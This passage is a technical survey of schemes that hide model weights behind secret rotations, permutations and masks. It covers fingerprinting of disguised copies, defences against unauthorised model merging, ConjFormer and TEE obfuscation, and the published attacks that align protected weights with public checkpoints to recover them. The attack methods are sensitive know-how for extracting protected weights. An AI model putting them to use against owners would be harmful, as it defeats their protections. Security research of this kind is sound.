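### Recognising a disguised copy

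An attacker who has the disguised weights can compute many more invariants. The best evidence on whether these identify a model comes from research on cases where a developer suspects that somebody has copied its model and released it under another name. The copier may hide the weights' origin with the same function-preserving transforms that the owner of a secret basis uses.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, list six such transforms for Llama-style models. The copier can:

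- shuffle the coordinates of the hidden state
- shuffle the neurons inside each feed-forward block
- rotate the hidden state
- rotate the queries and keys of each layer together
- replace the gains that follow each normalisation, and compensate in the next matrix
- scale one feed-forward matrix up and another down.

The proof that the outputs stay the same omits RoPE from its equations. RoPE rules out most rotations of the queries and keys, but it still allows the rotation of the hidden state.

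These transforms defeat HuRef, an earlier fingerprint that Boyi Zeng and colleagues designed to withstand simple disguises. HuRef multiplies the embedding table by pairs of weight matrices, such as the query and key matrices, so that a secret transform and its inverse cancel. But the products leave out the normalisation gains. If a copier rotates the hidden state and also replaces the gains, the new gains stand between the rotation and its inverse and stop them from cancelling. A rotation alone would not defeat HuRef in a model whose gains were all equal. The attention scores stay the same in either case, so HuRef fails because of its formula, and its failure does not show that the disguise removed every trace of the original.

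Zhu's group compared several models with Llama 2 7B. The table gives HuRef's similarity score for the query and key matrices and the result of a new test the group designed to work despite all six transforms.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | HuRef similarity | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, fine-tuned from it | 1.00 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llama 7B, independent | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| OpenLLaMA, independent | 0.11 | 0.29 |
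| AmberChat, independent | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 7B itself, disguised | 0.08 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Vicuna, disguised | 0.16 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

A disguised copy of Llama 2 is no more similar to Llama 2 by HuRef's measure than an unrelated model is. The new test still distinguishes disguised copies from unrelated models.

The new test works inside the feed-forward blocks, where a rotation of the hidden state has already cancelled. In a gated block, a "gate" matrix and an "up" matrix each give one number per neuron. Zhu's group conjectures that a copier who shuffles the neurons has to shuffle both matrices in the same way. The test runs the same text through both models and pairs each neuron in one model with a neuron in the other that has similar gate values. It then makes a second pairing from the up values alone. The two pairings agree if one model derives from the other, however the copier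 shuffled the neurons, and are unrelated if the models are independent. A rank correlation turns the agreement into a number between 0 and 1 for each block, and a standard formula combines the blocks.

If this number were a true p-value, pairs of independent models would produce all values between 0 and 1 equally often. Zhu and colleagues have no proof of this, but they found roughly that pattern in 141 independent pairs. All 69 related pairs gave values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The exponents can't be taken literally, because 141 pairs are only enough to check the test's behavior down to about 1%. But the exact calibration hardly matters here because the gap between the two groups is so wide.

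To check whether the test still works when a copier retrains part of the model, the group replaced each feed-forward block of Vicuna in turn with a new one trained from scratch to imitate it. The weakest result for a replaced block was about 10⁻²⁶. To check whether similar training could produce a false positive, the group trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data from different random starts and got values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at successive checkpoints. The steady fall is a little concerning, but four readings are too few to establish a trend, and the fully trained independent models in the main experiment had no surplus of low values.

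The test can also match individual blocks. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The test paired all 28 blocks of the smaller model with blocks of the larger one and showed that Meta had dropped blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29. An attacker could use such matches to decide which parts of a public checkpoint to compare with which parts of a protected model. However, the attacker needs the values inside the feed-forward blocks to run the test. Anyone with a complete rotated model can compute these values, but a TEE that withholds some layers or disguises the values separately might prevent this.

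Other fingerprints use singular values and can be computed without running the model. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) uses the singular values of products of weight matrices, chosen to withstand shuffling and rescaling, and *SELF* (2025) combines singular values with eigenvalues. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the singular values of the gate matrices alone clearly separate related models from unrelated ones. A pure rotation would leave those values unchanged, but replacing the gains stretches the stored matrix unevenly and can change them. Unrelated models may also resemble each other somewhat, because the weights of models with the same architecture tend towards a shared low-dimensional subspace, as *Who Built This Model?* (2026) notes.

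### Fitting a rotation between two models

Zhu's group also tried to undo the disguise by computing the rotation that best maps one model's weights onto the other's. They found this unreliable because a fitted rotation also aligned independent models. A best rotation always exists, so finding one doesn't show that two models are related.

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start from the same kind of fit but then ask whether chance could have produced the rotation it gives. Their method, MDIR, first appeared in August 2025. It relies on polar decomposition, which splits a square matrix into a symmetric part that only stretches and an orthogonal part that only rotates or reflects. Let E be the embedding table of one model and E' that of the other, with a row for each token they share. If E' is an exact rotated copy, then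 E' = ERᵀ and

EᵀE' = (EᵀE)Rᵀ.

The first factor on the right is symmetric and only stretches, so the orthogonal part of the product is Rᵀ itself. For the two tokens in the example, the product is ((−5.2, 16.4), (−7.6, 23.2)), which factors into ((10, 14), (14, 20)) and the transposed rotation ((0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6)). If training has also changed the second table, the orthogonal part is no longer exactly Rᵀ, but it is still the rotation that brings the two tables closest together.

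MDIR then measures how close the fitted rotation is to a permutation, including the one that leaves every coordinate in place. Zhang and Goldstein expect it to be close for related models because training should not rotate the basis. Rotating the whole model doesn't change its errors, so the gradient has no component in that direction. This argument is not exact for Adam, the usual training algorithm, because Adam adjusts each coordinate separately, but the experiments support it.

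To measure closeness, MDIR undoes the best-matching permutation and adds up the diagonal entries of what remains. For a perfect match the sum c equals the width n. For a random rotation and a fixed permutation, it is typically within a few units of zero. Since the method picks the best of n! permutations, it multiplies the probability by that number:

p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2).

For n = 896, the result is significant only if c exceeds about 102. Zhang and Goldstein deleted the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has that width, and trained a new one from zeros with a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5, which was not significant. After 4.8 billion, c was 255, and MDIR matched all 896 coordinates correctly. The new table ended up in the old basis, evidently because the rest of the network still used it.

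Zhang and Goldstein report a perfect score on LeaFBench, a benchmark for recognising related models, compared with 99.2% accuracy for HuRef. MDIR also reconstructed how developers had built some models, showing, for instance, that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by the last 24. Adding noise did not hide a model either. With noise as strong as the embedding weights, two test models did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam, but c was still above 99% of its maximum.

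MDIR found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which different companies trained from scratch. Zhang and Goldstein also trained four small models from two random initialisations on two datasets. MDIR matched the models that shared an initialisation and no others, regardless of the data they were trained on. It therefore detects only a shared initialisation, which models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint also have. It would not detect that a model had been trained from scratch to imitate another.

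A random secret rotation is harder for MDIR than any of these cases, because the fitted rotation will not be close to a permutation even if the fit is perfect. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that the embedding tables may then give no significant result. They suggest applying the fitted rotation to the attention matrices and checking for a match there, but their robustness experiments cover only noise and a new vocabulary. They also cannot guarantee that MDIR will recover a general invertible secret applied to the value and output matrices.

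The published tests therefore do not show that recognising the model lets anyone recover a random secret basis. Zhu's test identifies a rotated copy without finding the rotation, and MDIR computes a rotation but has not been shown to confirm a random one. But an attacker who recognises the model knows which public checkpoint to compare with the disguised weights, and the Haar argument does not protect against that comparison. With the right checkpoint, even simple invariants become useful. For example, a server in ConjFormer's setting could try to match rotated vectors with public ones by their lengths.

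## Does a public checkpoint reveal the secret basis?

An attacker who knows which public checkpoint a protected model came from has two versions of nearly the same weights. The checkpoint is an approximate copy in the original coordinates, and the protected model is an exact copy in secret ones. The attacker can then search for the change of basis that aligns the two. This has worked very well on models whose owners wanted to prevent merging, but it mostly failed on ConjFormer. Much of the difference seems to come from how far the weights had changed during fine-tuning.

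### Fitting a rotation to a rough copy

Finding the rotation that best maps one known matrix onto another is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The name comes from a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims, or cut off their limbs, to make them fit his bed. Given matrices M and N, the task is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

‖RM − N‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of RM and N. Peter Schönemann solved the problem in 1964. The solver computes NMᵀ and splits it into a product LΣKᵀ, where L and K are orthogonal and Σ only stretches. The best choice is R = LKᵀ, which keeps the turning and discards the stretching. MDIR makes the same calculation for embedding tables.

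A public checkpoint can reveal the secret basis even if the two matrices aren't exact rotations of each other. For example, the owner of the small network from the first section might have fine-tuned its first layer from a public checkpoint with slightly different entries.

| | First layer |
|---|---|
| Public checkpoint | ((1.1, 1.9), (2.9, 1.2)) |
| Private weights | ((1, 2), (3, 1)) |
| Released weights | ((−1.8, 0.4), (2.6, 2.2)) |
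| Weights recovered by the best rotation | ((0.98, 1.99), (3.01, 1.01)) |

The best fit is a rotation of 52.7 degrees, close to the true angle of 53.1. After undoing the fitted rotation, the attacker has weights about ten times closer to the private ones than the checkpoint was. The attacker has learned most of the private update, even though the checkpoint contains none of it. This is possible because a rotation of the plane has only one adjustable number, while the matrix has four. The fit can absorb only the part of the update that looks like a small rotation, and that part is small here.

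Allowing any matrix T in the fit, instead of only rotations, can give a worse result, because some T turns the released layer into the checkpoint exactly. The attacker then "recovers" only the checkpoint's public weights, ((1.1, 1.9), (2.9, 1.2)).

### Making a model unmergeable

Developers often publish a fine-tuned model under a licence that restricts its reuse, but a free-rider can still merge it with other models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. In task arithmetic, a standard merging method, the free-rider subtracts the checkpoint from each model, scales the differences and adds them all back to the checkpoint. Merging takes almost no computation, and the merged model can often do every task reasonably well. A secret basis can spoil such a merge, as it did in the small network. These defences keep only the basis secret, because everyone has a complete working model.

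In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) proposed an early defence of this kind, called PaRaMS. It reorders the neurons in each feed-forward block, choosing the order that puts the weights as far as possible from the checkpoint. In each attention head, it multiplies the coordinates by random factors that cancel between query and key and between value and output. To test it, they fine-tuned ViT-B/32, an image model from OpenAI's CLIP family, to read house numbers and merged it with models for six other tasks. PaRaMS reduced the merged model's accuracy from 84.13% to 7.12%. On Llama 2, a language model, it reduced accuracy at classifying emotions from 97.6% to 21.4%.

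Wei's group then attacked its own defence. A free-rider can solve the same problem in reverse, looking for the order and factors that bring the weights as close as possible to the checkpoint. This attack restored the merged image model's accuracy to 80.32%. Wei and colleagues argue that PaRaMS still has some value because the free-rider has to know the method beforehand and solve an optimisation problem. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should not count on the method staying secret, and a standard algorithm solves the optimisation problem. The secret order is also not random, since the published recipe derives it from the weights and the checkpoint.

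A variant that also sets a random 10% of the weights to zero held the same attacker to 64.35% and lowered the model's accuracy on its own task by about one point. Zeroing weights changes the model's function, so the extra protection comes from damage that the attacker cannot undo rather than from a better-hidden basis.

MergeLock, described by Wang, Yang and colleagues in *Model Unmerging* (2025), fits the definition of a key much better. It does not change the feed-forward blocks. It puts random invertible matrices between query and key and between value and output, with different matrices for each layer and head. Each matrix is the product of a random matrix, a permutation and a set of scale factors. The owner can give the matrices to authorised users, who can then restore the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning had moved the query and key matrices of one model an average of 0.3 from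 the checkpoint. PaRaMS increased this distance to 20.1 and MergeLock to 270.3.

Wang's group tested whether an attacker could align the protected weights with those of another model fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. For each protection method, the table gives the average accuracy when the group merged a protected model separately with seven others.

| Protected model | No protection | PaRaMS, aligned | MergeLock | MergeLock, aligned |
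|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (SUN397) | 78.1 | 77.8 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 90.8 | 90.8 | 7.1 | 22.5 |

Alignment undid PaRaMS almost completely but barely helped against MergeLock, where the average distance for the query and key matrices fell only from 270.3 to 237.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that MergeLock is robust to such attacks, but they allowed the attacker to use only rotations, for which the Procrustes solution gives an exact formula. MergeLock's matrices also stretch and squeeze, which no rotation can undo, so the test showed only that alignment by rotation fails.

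Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) assume in *Do Not Merge My Model!* that the attacker has read the papers describing the defence, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Their method, MergeBarrier, multiplies the query and key matrices by a shared orthogonal matrix, which they choose to damage a merge rather than draw at random. The most damaging matrix would reverse every direction, but that would be too easy to guess, so they reverse only the directions in which the weights are strongest. The basis therefore depends mainly on the weights themselves, which makes it less like a key than MergeLock's random matrices.

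In the feed-forward blocks, MergeBarrier replaces the activation function and the following matrix with a polynomial that gives nearly the same results. The paper argues that the small approximation error makes recovering the original weights infeasible by turning it into an instance of Learning with Errors. This reduction goes in the wrong direction, as did the one in the argument for ArrowCloak. The scheme also lacks the modulus and the independent random errors that make Learning with Errors hard.

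### The Anchor-Guided Attack

In June 2026, a single method overcame all three defences. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, call it the Anchor-Guided Attack, because it uses the public checkpoint as a fixed point of reference. If W₀ is a matrix from the checkpoint, τ the private update and P the secret matrix, the owner releases

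W' = (W₀ + τ)P = W₀P + τP.

Guo's group found that τP is typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than W₀P, so the protected matrix W' is approximately W₀P, a transformed copy of a matrix that anyone can download. For each attention matrix, the attack uses ordinary least squares to find the T that brings W'T as close as possible to W₀. It can handle MergeLock because it does not require T to be a rotation.

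For reordered feed-forward blocks, the attack pairs each neuron with the public neuron whose weights point in the most similar direction. It replaces MergeBarrier's polynomials with the public feed-forward layers, without trying to invert the polynomials. The group applied the attack to every model before merging, so the attacker doesn't need to know which models are protected or how.

The group merged eight versions of ViT-B/32 by task arithmetic, protecting a different one each time, and measured the merged model's accuracy on the protected model's task. The table gives the averages over the eight tasks.

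| Defence | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.23 | |
| PaRaMS | 5.49 | 66.39 |
| MergeLock | 5.10 | 66.39 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.32 | 60.80 |
| All three together | 4.16 | 60.66 |

Combining the defences added almost no protection. On ViT-L/14, a larger image model, the attack raised the MergeLock-protected model's score from 4.27% to 82.72%, compared with 84.58% for the unprotected model. On Qwen2-7B, a language model, the average score on three tests rose from 2.26 to 49.01, compared with 49.10 without protection. The Qwen figure needs some care because that model uses RoPE, which does not allow general matrices between query and key. MergeLock must therefore have either used a restricted form there or changed the model's outputs.

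The owners wanted to stop people from merging their models, and the attack broke all three defences by that standard. MergeLock's random matrices resembled a key, but a free-rider with the checkpoint could get around them by solving linear equations.

### What the attack actually recovers

Guo's group also offers a proof that the attack recovers the private weights. Their Theorem 1, which covers the attention matrices, bounds the distance between the recovered weights and the private ones by ‖τ‖, the size of the private update. They call this error negligible because τ is tiny compared with the weights.

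But the public checkpoint also meets this bound, since its distance from the private weights is by definition ‖τ‖, the norm of the private update. An attacker could ignore the protected model, return the checkpoint, and satisfy the theorem. This would recover none of the private update, which is all the owner has to protect.

The proof itself makes it possible to say more. The recovered matrix turns out to be

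W'T = ΠW₀,

where Π projects onto the column space of the private matrix, which is the set of all vectors one can build by adding multiples of its columns. The attack therefore takes the public weights and moves them the shortest distance that fits them into this space. Whatever it learns about the private model comes from the space, and everything else comes from the checkpoint.

How much this reveals depends on the shape of the matrix. Suppose the private matrix is a single column, (3, 4), the secret factor is 2, and the public column is (3.2, 3.9). The attacker sees (6, 8), and the multiple of it closest to the public column is (3.02, 4.03). This estimate has exactly the same direction as the private column, and only its length comes from the public model. But if the matrix is square and invertible, its columns span the whole space, so Π leaves the public matrix unchanged and the attack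 returns the public checkpoint, as the unrestricted fit did in the small network.

The attention heads in ViT-B/32 fall between these extremes if the attacker treats them separately. Each head has a 768 by 64 query matrix, so its columns span a twelfth of the available dimensions. If the private update were spread evenly over all directions, the attack would miss about a twelfth of it, measured by squared size. But if the attacker fits all twelve heads together, the matrix is 768 by 768 and the attack misses the whole update. Theorem 1 gives the same guarantee in both cases.

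The formula does not contain P either, so the result should be the same for any invertible secret. This matches the experiments, in which the PaRaMS and MergeLock scores after the attack differ by at most 0.02 points on each of the eight tasks.

Restored accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the public checkpoint can already do some of the tasks. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of the public ViT-B/32 on seven of the eight tasks. The table compares these figures with those of Guo's group.

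| Task | Public checkpoint alone | Merge without protection | Merge with MergeBarrier | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 59.4 | 55.5 | 10.0 | 52.4 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 60.3 | 60.2 | 19.2 | 56.8 |
| Textures | 44.1 | 47.0 | 23.1 | 42.9 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 45.5 | 69.3 | 22.0 | 62.2 |
| Traffic signs | 32.3 | 63.2 | 18.5 | 53.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 48.0 | 97.6 | 70.6 | 86.1 |
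| House numbers | 31.4 | 83.3 | 45.1 | 73.8 |

On the first three tasks, the merge after the attack does worse than the checkpoint alone, so its accuracy is no evidence that any private knowledge survived. On the other four it does much better. Some of that gain may come from the other models in the merge, since a model trained on house numbers can help with handwritten digits, and one trained on aerial scenes can help with satellite images. No other task is as obviously related to traffic signs, so the rise from 32.3% to 53.7% there is the best evidence that part of the private update survived. Even this part may never have been hidden, because MergeBarrier does not disguise the value and output matrices.

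The question is even harder to answer for MergeLock because it leaves the feed-forward blocks undisguised, and these contain about two thirds of the weights in each transformer block of ViT-B/32. The attack could have returned the public attention weights throughout and still passed on most of the private update. Repeating the merge with public attention weights in place of the recovered ones would help show whether this happened, but the main experiments do not include that comparison. Guo and colleagues report that models perform almost as well on their own tasks after the attack as before, so the attack does little harm, but the feed-forward blocks could account for this too.

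Their Theorem 2 gives a much stronger result for reordered neurons. A permutation can't be slightly wrong the way a general matrix can. If the private update is small enough compared with the differences between neurons, the best match is exactly the right order, and undoing it recovers the private weights with no error. Against PaRaMS, the attack can therefore recover the whole private update in the feed-forward blocks.

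### Moving further from the checkpoint

Guo's group also proposes a countermeasure, Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the owner adds a penalty that pushes the attention weights away from the checkpoint until the distance reaches a chosen fraction of the checkpoint's size, 5% in the experiments. The owner then applies random invertible matrices, as in MergeLock. The resulting ViT-B/32 averaged 88.11% on its own tasks, compared with 88.81% after ordinary fine-tuning.

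The attack was now much less effective, raising the average accuracy after merging from 4.63% to 27.42%, compared with 66.39% for MergeLock. An attacker would have done better to use the public checkpoint, which averages 45.8% on the seven tasks in the table above. The group also tested MergeGuard, another defence that acts during training. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) reports that merging lowers accuracy by an average of 52 points for models protected by MergeGuard and 31 points for those protected by PaRaMS. The Anchor-Guided Attack raised the accuracy of merges with MergeGuard from 33.97% to 50.56%.

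This comparison helps separate the effect of the basis from that of the distance, because the secret matrices were of the same kind with and without the penalty and only the distance from the checkpoint changed. It also shows again that Theorem 1 guarantees little. If training stopped near the 5% margin, the recovered attention weights were within about 5% of the private ones but useless for merging, because the feed-forward blocks had adapted to the exact private weights.

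However, the experiments lack an important control for distance from the checkpoint. Weights further from it may merge badly even in their original basis, so some of the protection may not come from secrecy. The group also tested the countermeasure only against its own attack. At a 5% distance, the checkpoint is still twenty times larger than the private update, and a better fitting method might use it to recover more of the secret basis.

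Jang and colleagues don't use a secret basis. Their method, TRAP², trains the private update to work at full strength but fail when it is scaled up or down, as usually happens in merging. It also works for developers who publish only a small add-on to a public model, where PaRaMS and MergeLock can't rewrite the base weights to match. Anyone can still recover the update by subtracting the base model's weights, so the protection depends on the update being hard to use in a merge.

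### ConjFormer's test of a random rotation

Unlike the merging defences, ConjFormer conceals the hidden state with a random rotation. Yukhimchuk and colleagues designed it to keep a client's text from the server. In ordinary split inference, the client looks up the token vectors and sends them to the server, which can then compare each vector with the public embedding table to find the closest token. ConjFormer is meant to prevent this comparison.

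The client fine-tunes a public model privately and draws a secret rotation U for the hidden state. It also draws separate secrets for each block, namely rotations inside the attention heads and a permutation of the feed-forward neurons. If W_Q is a fine-tuned query matrix and O the secret of its block, the client uploads

W'_Q = O W_Q Uᵀ.

During use, the client sends rotated token vectors, the server runs them through the rotated blocks, and the client rotates the result back before choosing the next token. The client keeps the fine-tuned embedding table and the output head.

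The change to normalisation that makes this possible has little effect on performance. The group trained Llama 3.2 1B and three sizes of GPT-2 with and without it. The change raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by between 0.13% and 1.97%. After fine-tuning on medical abstracts from PubMed, the differences ranged from a 1.00% improvement to a 0.40% loss. Existing models can also be switched to the new normalisation, and they recovered their original perplexity within 2,000 steps of further training.

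The rotation alone does not protect the text, because it preserves the vectors' lengths, which all differ in a typical embedding table. If the client uses the public table unchanged, the server can look up each token by its length with close to 100% accuracy. Fine-tuning the table changes the lengths, and this attack recovered nothing in the group's final tests.

The group then tried to find U by comparing the uploaded weights with the checkpoint. This is harder than the ordinary Procrustes problem because each matrix has an unknown rotation on both sides, and no formula gives the best pair of rotations. One attack solves for O with U fixed, then for U with O fixed, and repeats this 1,000 times. It can use only the query and key matrices of a single block because each block has its own O.

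A stronger attack removes O first. Multiplying the transposed key matrix by the query matrix gives

W'_Kᵀ W'_Q = U W_Kᵀ OᵀO W_Q Uᵀ = U (W_Kᵀ W_Q) Uᵀ,

because OᵀO is the identity. The attacker now has one such product from every block, all disguised by the same U, and searches for the rotation that best maps the public products onto them. Once either attack has an estimate of U, it rotates the client's vectors back and looks for the nearest public tokens.

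The table shows how often the correct token was among the attacker's ten best guesses after fine-tuning. In the column without rotation, the server compares vectors directly with the public table.

| Model | No rotation | Rotation, alternating attack | Rotation, product attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 35.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 39.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
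| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The paper's abstract describes this as a fall from over 35% to at most 1.3%. The 35% figure applies only to the GPT-2 models, and the 1.3% comes from Llama, where the success rate fell from 16.8%. The group calls the remaining success near-random. Picking ten tokens at random would succeed about 0.02% of the time for GPT-2 and 0.008% for Llama, so 1% is well above chance. But each run tested only 128 tokens, so 1% is about one token.

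These results are better evidence for a secret rotation than anything from the merging defences, because the secret is random and the attacks target it directly. But the attacks are the designers' own, and the models have about one billion parameters or fewer. Both attacks improve a guess step by step and can get stuck on a poor one. Neither uses the feed-forward matrices, although these contain most of the weights in each block and are rotated by the same U.

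The attacker had plenty of data, since each of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 blocks provides a product of about 4.2 million numbers and U has only 2.1 million free parameters. Either fine-tuning had destroyed most of the resemblance to the checkpoint, or the search failed to find a rotation that the data would have supported. The group's measurements somewhat favour the first explanation, because both attacks did worse as fine-tuning continued. But a greater distance from the checkpoint can also make the search harder. Starting the search from the true rotation would help distinguish the two explanations, because if the search stayed there, it would show that the weights still identified that rotation.

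### Whether the basis or the distance keeps the secret

Yukhimchuk's group fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻³, more than three times the highest rate it used in pretraining. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. The group chose a large one to move the model far from the checkpoint, which it says was necessary to weaken the attacks. The low recovery rates therefore come from a model that its owner deliberately pushed away from the checkpoint, as in Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning.

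With the same fine-tuning but no rotation, the server still had the right token among its ten best guesses for 17% to 39% of tokens. The rotation reduced this to about 1% against the attacks the group tried. The secret basis therefore adds protection in ConjFormer, but only after fine-tuning has changed the weights enough that the public checkpoint reveals little about the basis. Ordinary fine-tuning did not protect MergeLock's random matrices in this way, and the free-rider could bypass them.

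It is uncertain how much moving that far harms a model's performance. The perplexity comparison is between two models the group fine-tuned at the same high rate, so it measures the effect of the new normalisation and not of the rate. Aggressive fine-tuning can make a model lose earlier knowledge, and a test on medical abstracts alone would not reveal this. The 0.7-point loss from Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning in image classification is a more direct estimate, though for a different kind of model and probably a different distance.

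Distance from the public checkpoint also lacks most of the practical advantages of a key. An owner can draw a new rotation in seconds, but moving the weights somewhere else takes more training. The private update comes from the owner's data and training method, not from a random draw, and nobody has shown how hard it is to predict. A server that had trained on similar text, for example, might have a model closer to the private one than the public checkpoint is, which would give it a better starting point for the same attacks.

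In ConjFormer, a single token processed alone produces one attention score in every head, and together these scores form a fingerprint that no rotation changes. A server could collect fingerprints over many sessions and match them to the vocabulary, much as a codebreaker solves a substitution cipher. Drawing a new rotation would not help, so the client has to change the weights instead. Yukhimchuk's group found that further fine-tuning made the matches much less accurate.

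Most companies fine-tune a model to improve it at some task, and have no reason to change its weights more than that requires. In Wang's measurements, the change from fine-tuning was tiny compared with what the secret matrices added, and in Guo's, the private update was hundreds of times smaller than the checkpoint. For such a model, the public checkpoint will therefore probably reveal most of the secret basis. ArrowMatch, an attack on models that run partly inside a TEE, also exploits the similarity between fine-tuned weights and a public checkpoint.

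## Can transforms cheap enough for a device hide the weights?

The systems that ArrowMatch attacks keep their secrets in a TEE and let the device's ordinary graphics processor multiply by disguised weights. Unlike a free-rider in the merging defences, the attacker doesn't have a complete working model. But the TEE has to undo the disguise quickly, which rules out most transforms, and researchers have broken several of the rest since 2023.

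The arrangement makes sense only where the fast processor is untrusted. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that a graphics processor generated text 10 to 27 times faster than a TEE on an Intel processor. Some newer server chips have their own protected mode. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, this mode slows most language-model queries by less than 7%, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). An owner who can count on such a chip has little need to disguise the weights. But Liu and colleagues note that mature support for such modes is largely limited to recent NVIDIA server hardware, so phones and most personal computers still need some other protection.

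### What the TEE can afford

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that multiplying by weight matrices takes up about two thirds of a transformer's computation, and the products inside attention another quarter. The TEE usually runs only the remaining steps, such as normalisation and activation functions. In each layer, the graphics processor multiplies an input matrix X, with one row per token, by a weight matrix W. Each column of W holds the weights that produce one output number, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

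Slalom, a system that Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2019, uses this split to hide the user's input but not the weights. The TEE adds random numbers R to the input, the graphics processor returns (X + R)W, and the TEE subtracts RW. The subtraction takes little computation because R does not depend on the input, so the TEE can have RW ready in advance.

The same trick does not work for weights. Suppose the TEE releases W + M, where every entry of M is random, and later subtracts XM from the result. Zhou and colleagues call this mask secure but self-defeating, because computing XM takes as much work as computing XW. The TEE cannot prepare XM beforehand, since the input X arrives only when somebody uses the model. A dense secret rotation Q has the same drawback, because the graphics processor returns XWQ and the TEE has to multiply the whole result by Qᵀ.

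The table shows the computation required for a square layer of width 768 and an input of 100 tokens. The original product takes about 59 million multiplications.

| Disguise | Multiplications in the TEE | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask on every entry | 59 million | Almost nothing |
| Rotation that mixes all columns | 59 million | Lengths of the rows and angles between them |
| Random mask on 1% of entries | 590,000 | The other 99% of entries |
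| Multiples of one mask column | 154,000 | Each column, apart from its part along the mask |
| A secret scale for each column | 77,000 | The direction of each column |
| A secret order of the columns | None | Every column, in the wrong place |

Zhou's group showed that the weight disguises in several published schemes are combinations of the four low-compute operations at the bottom of the table. (The mask may use a few columns instead of one.) Some rotations, such as the Hadamard matrices in LLA, take much less computation than a dense one, but their speed comes from a public structure, which leaves far less to keep secret.

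### ShadowNet sends its masks along with the weights

ShadowNet, which Zhichuang Sun and colleagues presented in 2023, protects image networks by masking and shuffling the columns of their weight matrices. It draws a small set of random mask columns and adds one of them to each weight column. It also sends the masks to the graphics processor as extra columns, which make the matrix 20% wider, and a secret shuffle hides which columns are which. The graphics processor multiplies everything, so the TEE can remove a mask's effect by subtracting one output from another instead of computing that effect itself. The TEE also masks the inputs in the same way as Slalom, as *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes.

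ShadowNet hides the value and position of every weight column, but the released matrix contains each mask both by itself and added to weights. For example, the columns (42, −69, 26) and (40, −70, 25) look equally random, but subtracting the second from the first gives the hidden weight column, (2, 1, 1). An attacker does not know beforehand which columns share a mask, but Zhang and colleagues found that the masks vary far more than trained weights do, so a difference in which the masks cancel is easy to recognise.

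After that, only the order of the columns is still secret, and an attacker can recover most of it from the public checkpoint. Zhang's group put more than 95% of the columns back in their original places. They then built surrogate models for each combination of three networks and four datasets. In ten of the twelve combinations, the surrogate came within five percentage points of what an attacker could achieve with no protection. In the other two, it fell short by 16 and 41 points.

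Zhang's group concluded that owners should keep private weights off the graphics processor rather than disguise them. In their design, TEESlice, the graphics processor runs an unmodified public model, and the owner trains small private additions that run inside the TEE. Surrogates of TEESlice models were on average 1.23 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with more than four times for unprotected models. TEESlice needs no secret transform, but the owner has to train the model this way from the start.

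### ArrowMatch and the direction of a column

Wang and Dong's group listed eight earlier schemes for protecting weights on a device. They judged that seven of them, including ShadowNet, leave the direction of each column recoverable. Shuffling moves a column without changing it, and scaling changes its length but not its direction.

Fine-tuning hardly changes the columns' direction either. Across three models and four datasets, the typical cosine distance between a private column and the public column it came from was 0.0006, or an angle of about 2 degrees. The next most similar public column was at a distance of 0.80, or about 78 degrees. Each disguised column therefore still points in almost the same direction as its public original, and no other public column is close.

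ArrowMatch uses these directions to undo the shuffle. It then estimates the scales by comparing lengths with the public columns, and corrects them with a short round of training on less than 1% of the original amount of data. When Wang and colleagues tested it on five schemes, using BERT, two sizes of GPT-2 and an image model, ViT, it restored at least 99.98% of the columns to their places. An attacker who can match columns one at a time does not have to search through the huge number of possible orders that gave CENTAUR's designers confidence.

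The resulting surrogates were on average 1.67 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times for unprotected models. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the baseline for ViT was 44%, ArrowMatch reached 87% to 90% depending on the scheme, and the unprotected model scored 93%.

These schemes had looked safe because their designers had tried a much weaker attack, which trains directly from the disguised weights. Wang's group repeated this test and got surrogates with only 0.64 times the baseline's accuracy, not much better than guessing. The attacker would have done better to start from the public checkpoint. The test shows that the disguise makes the weights useless to an attacker who doesn't try to remove it. The experiment in *Keys in the Weights* showed much the same for a wrong basis.

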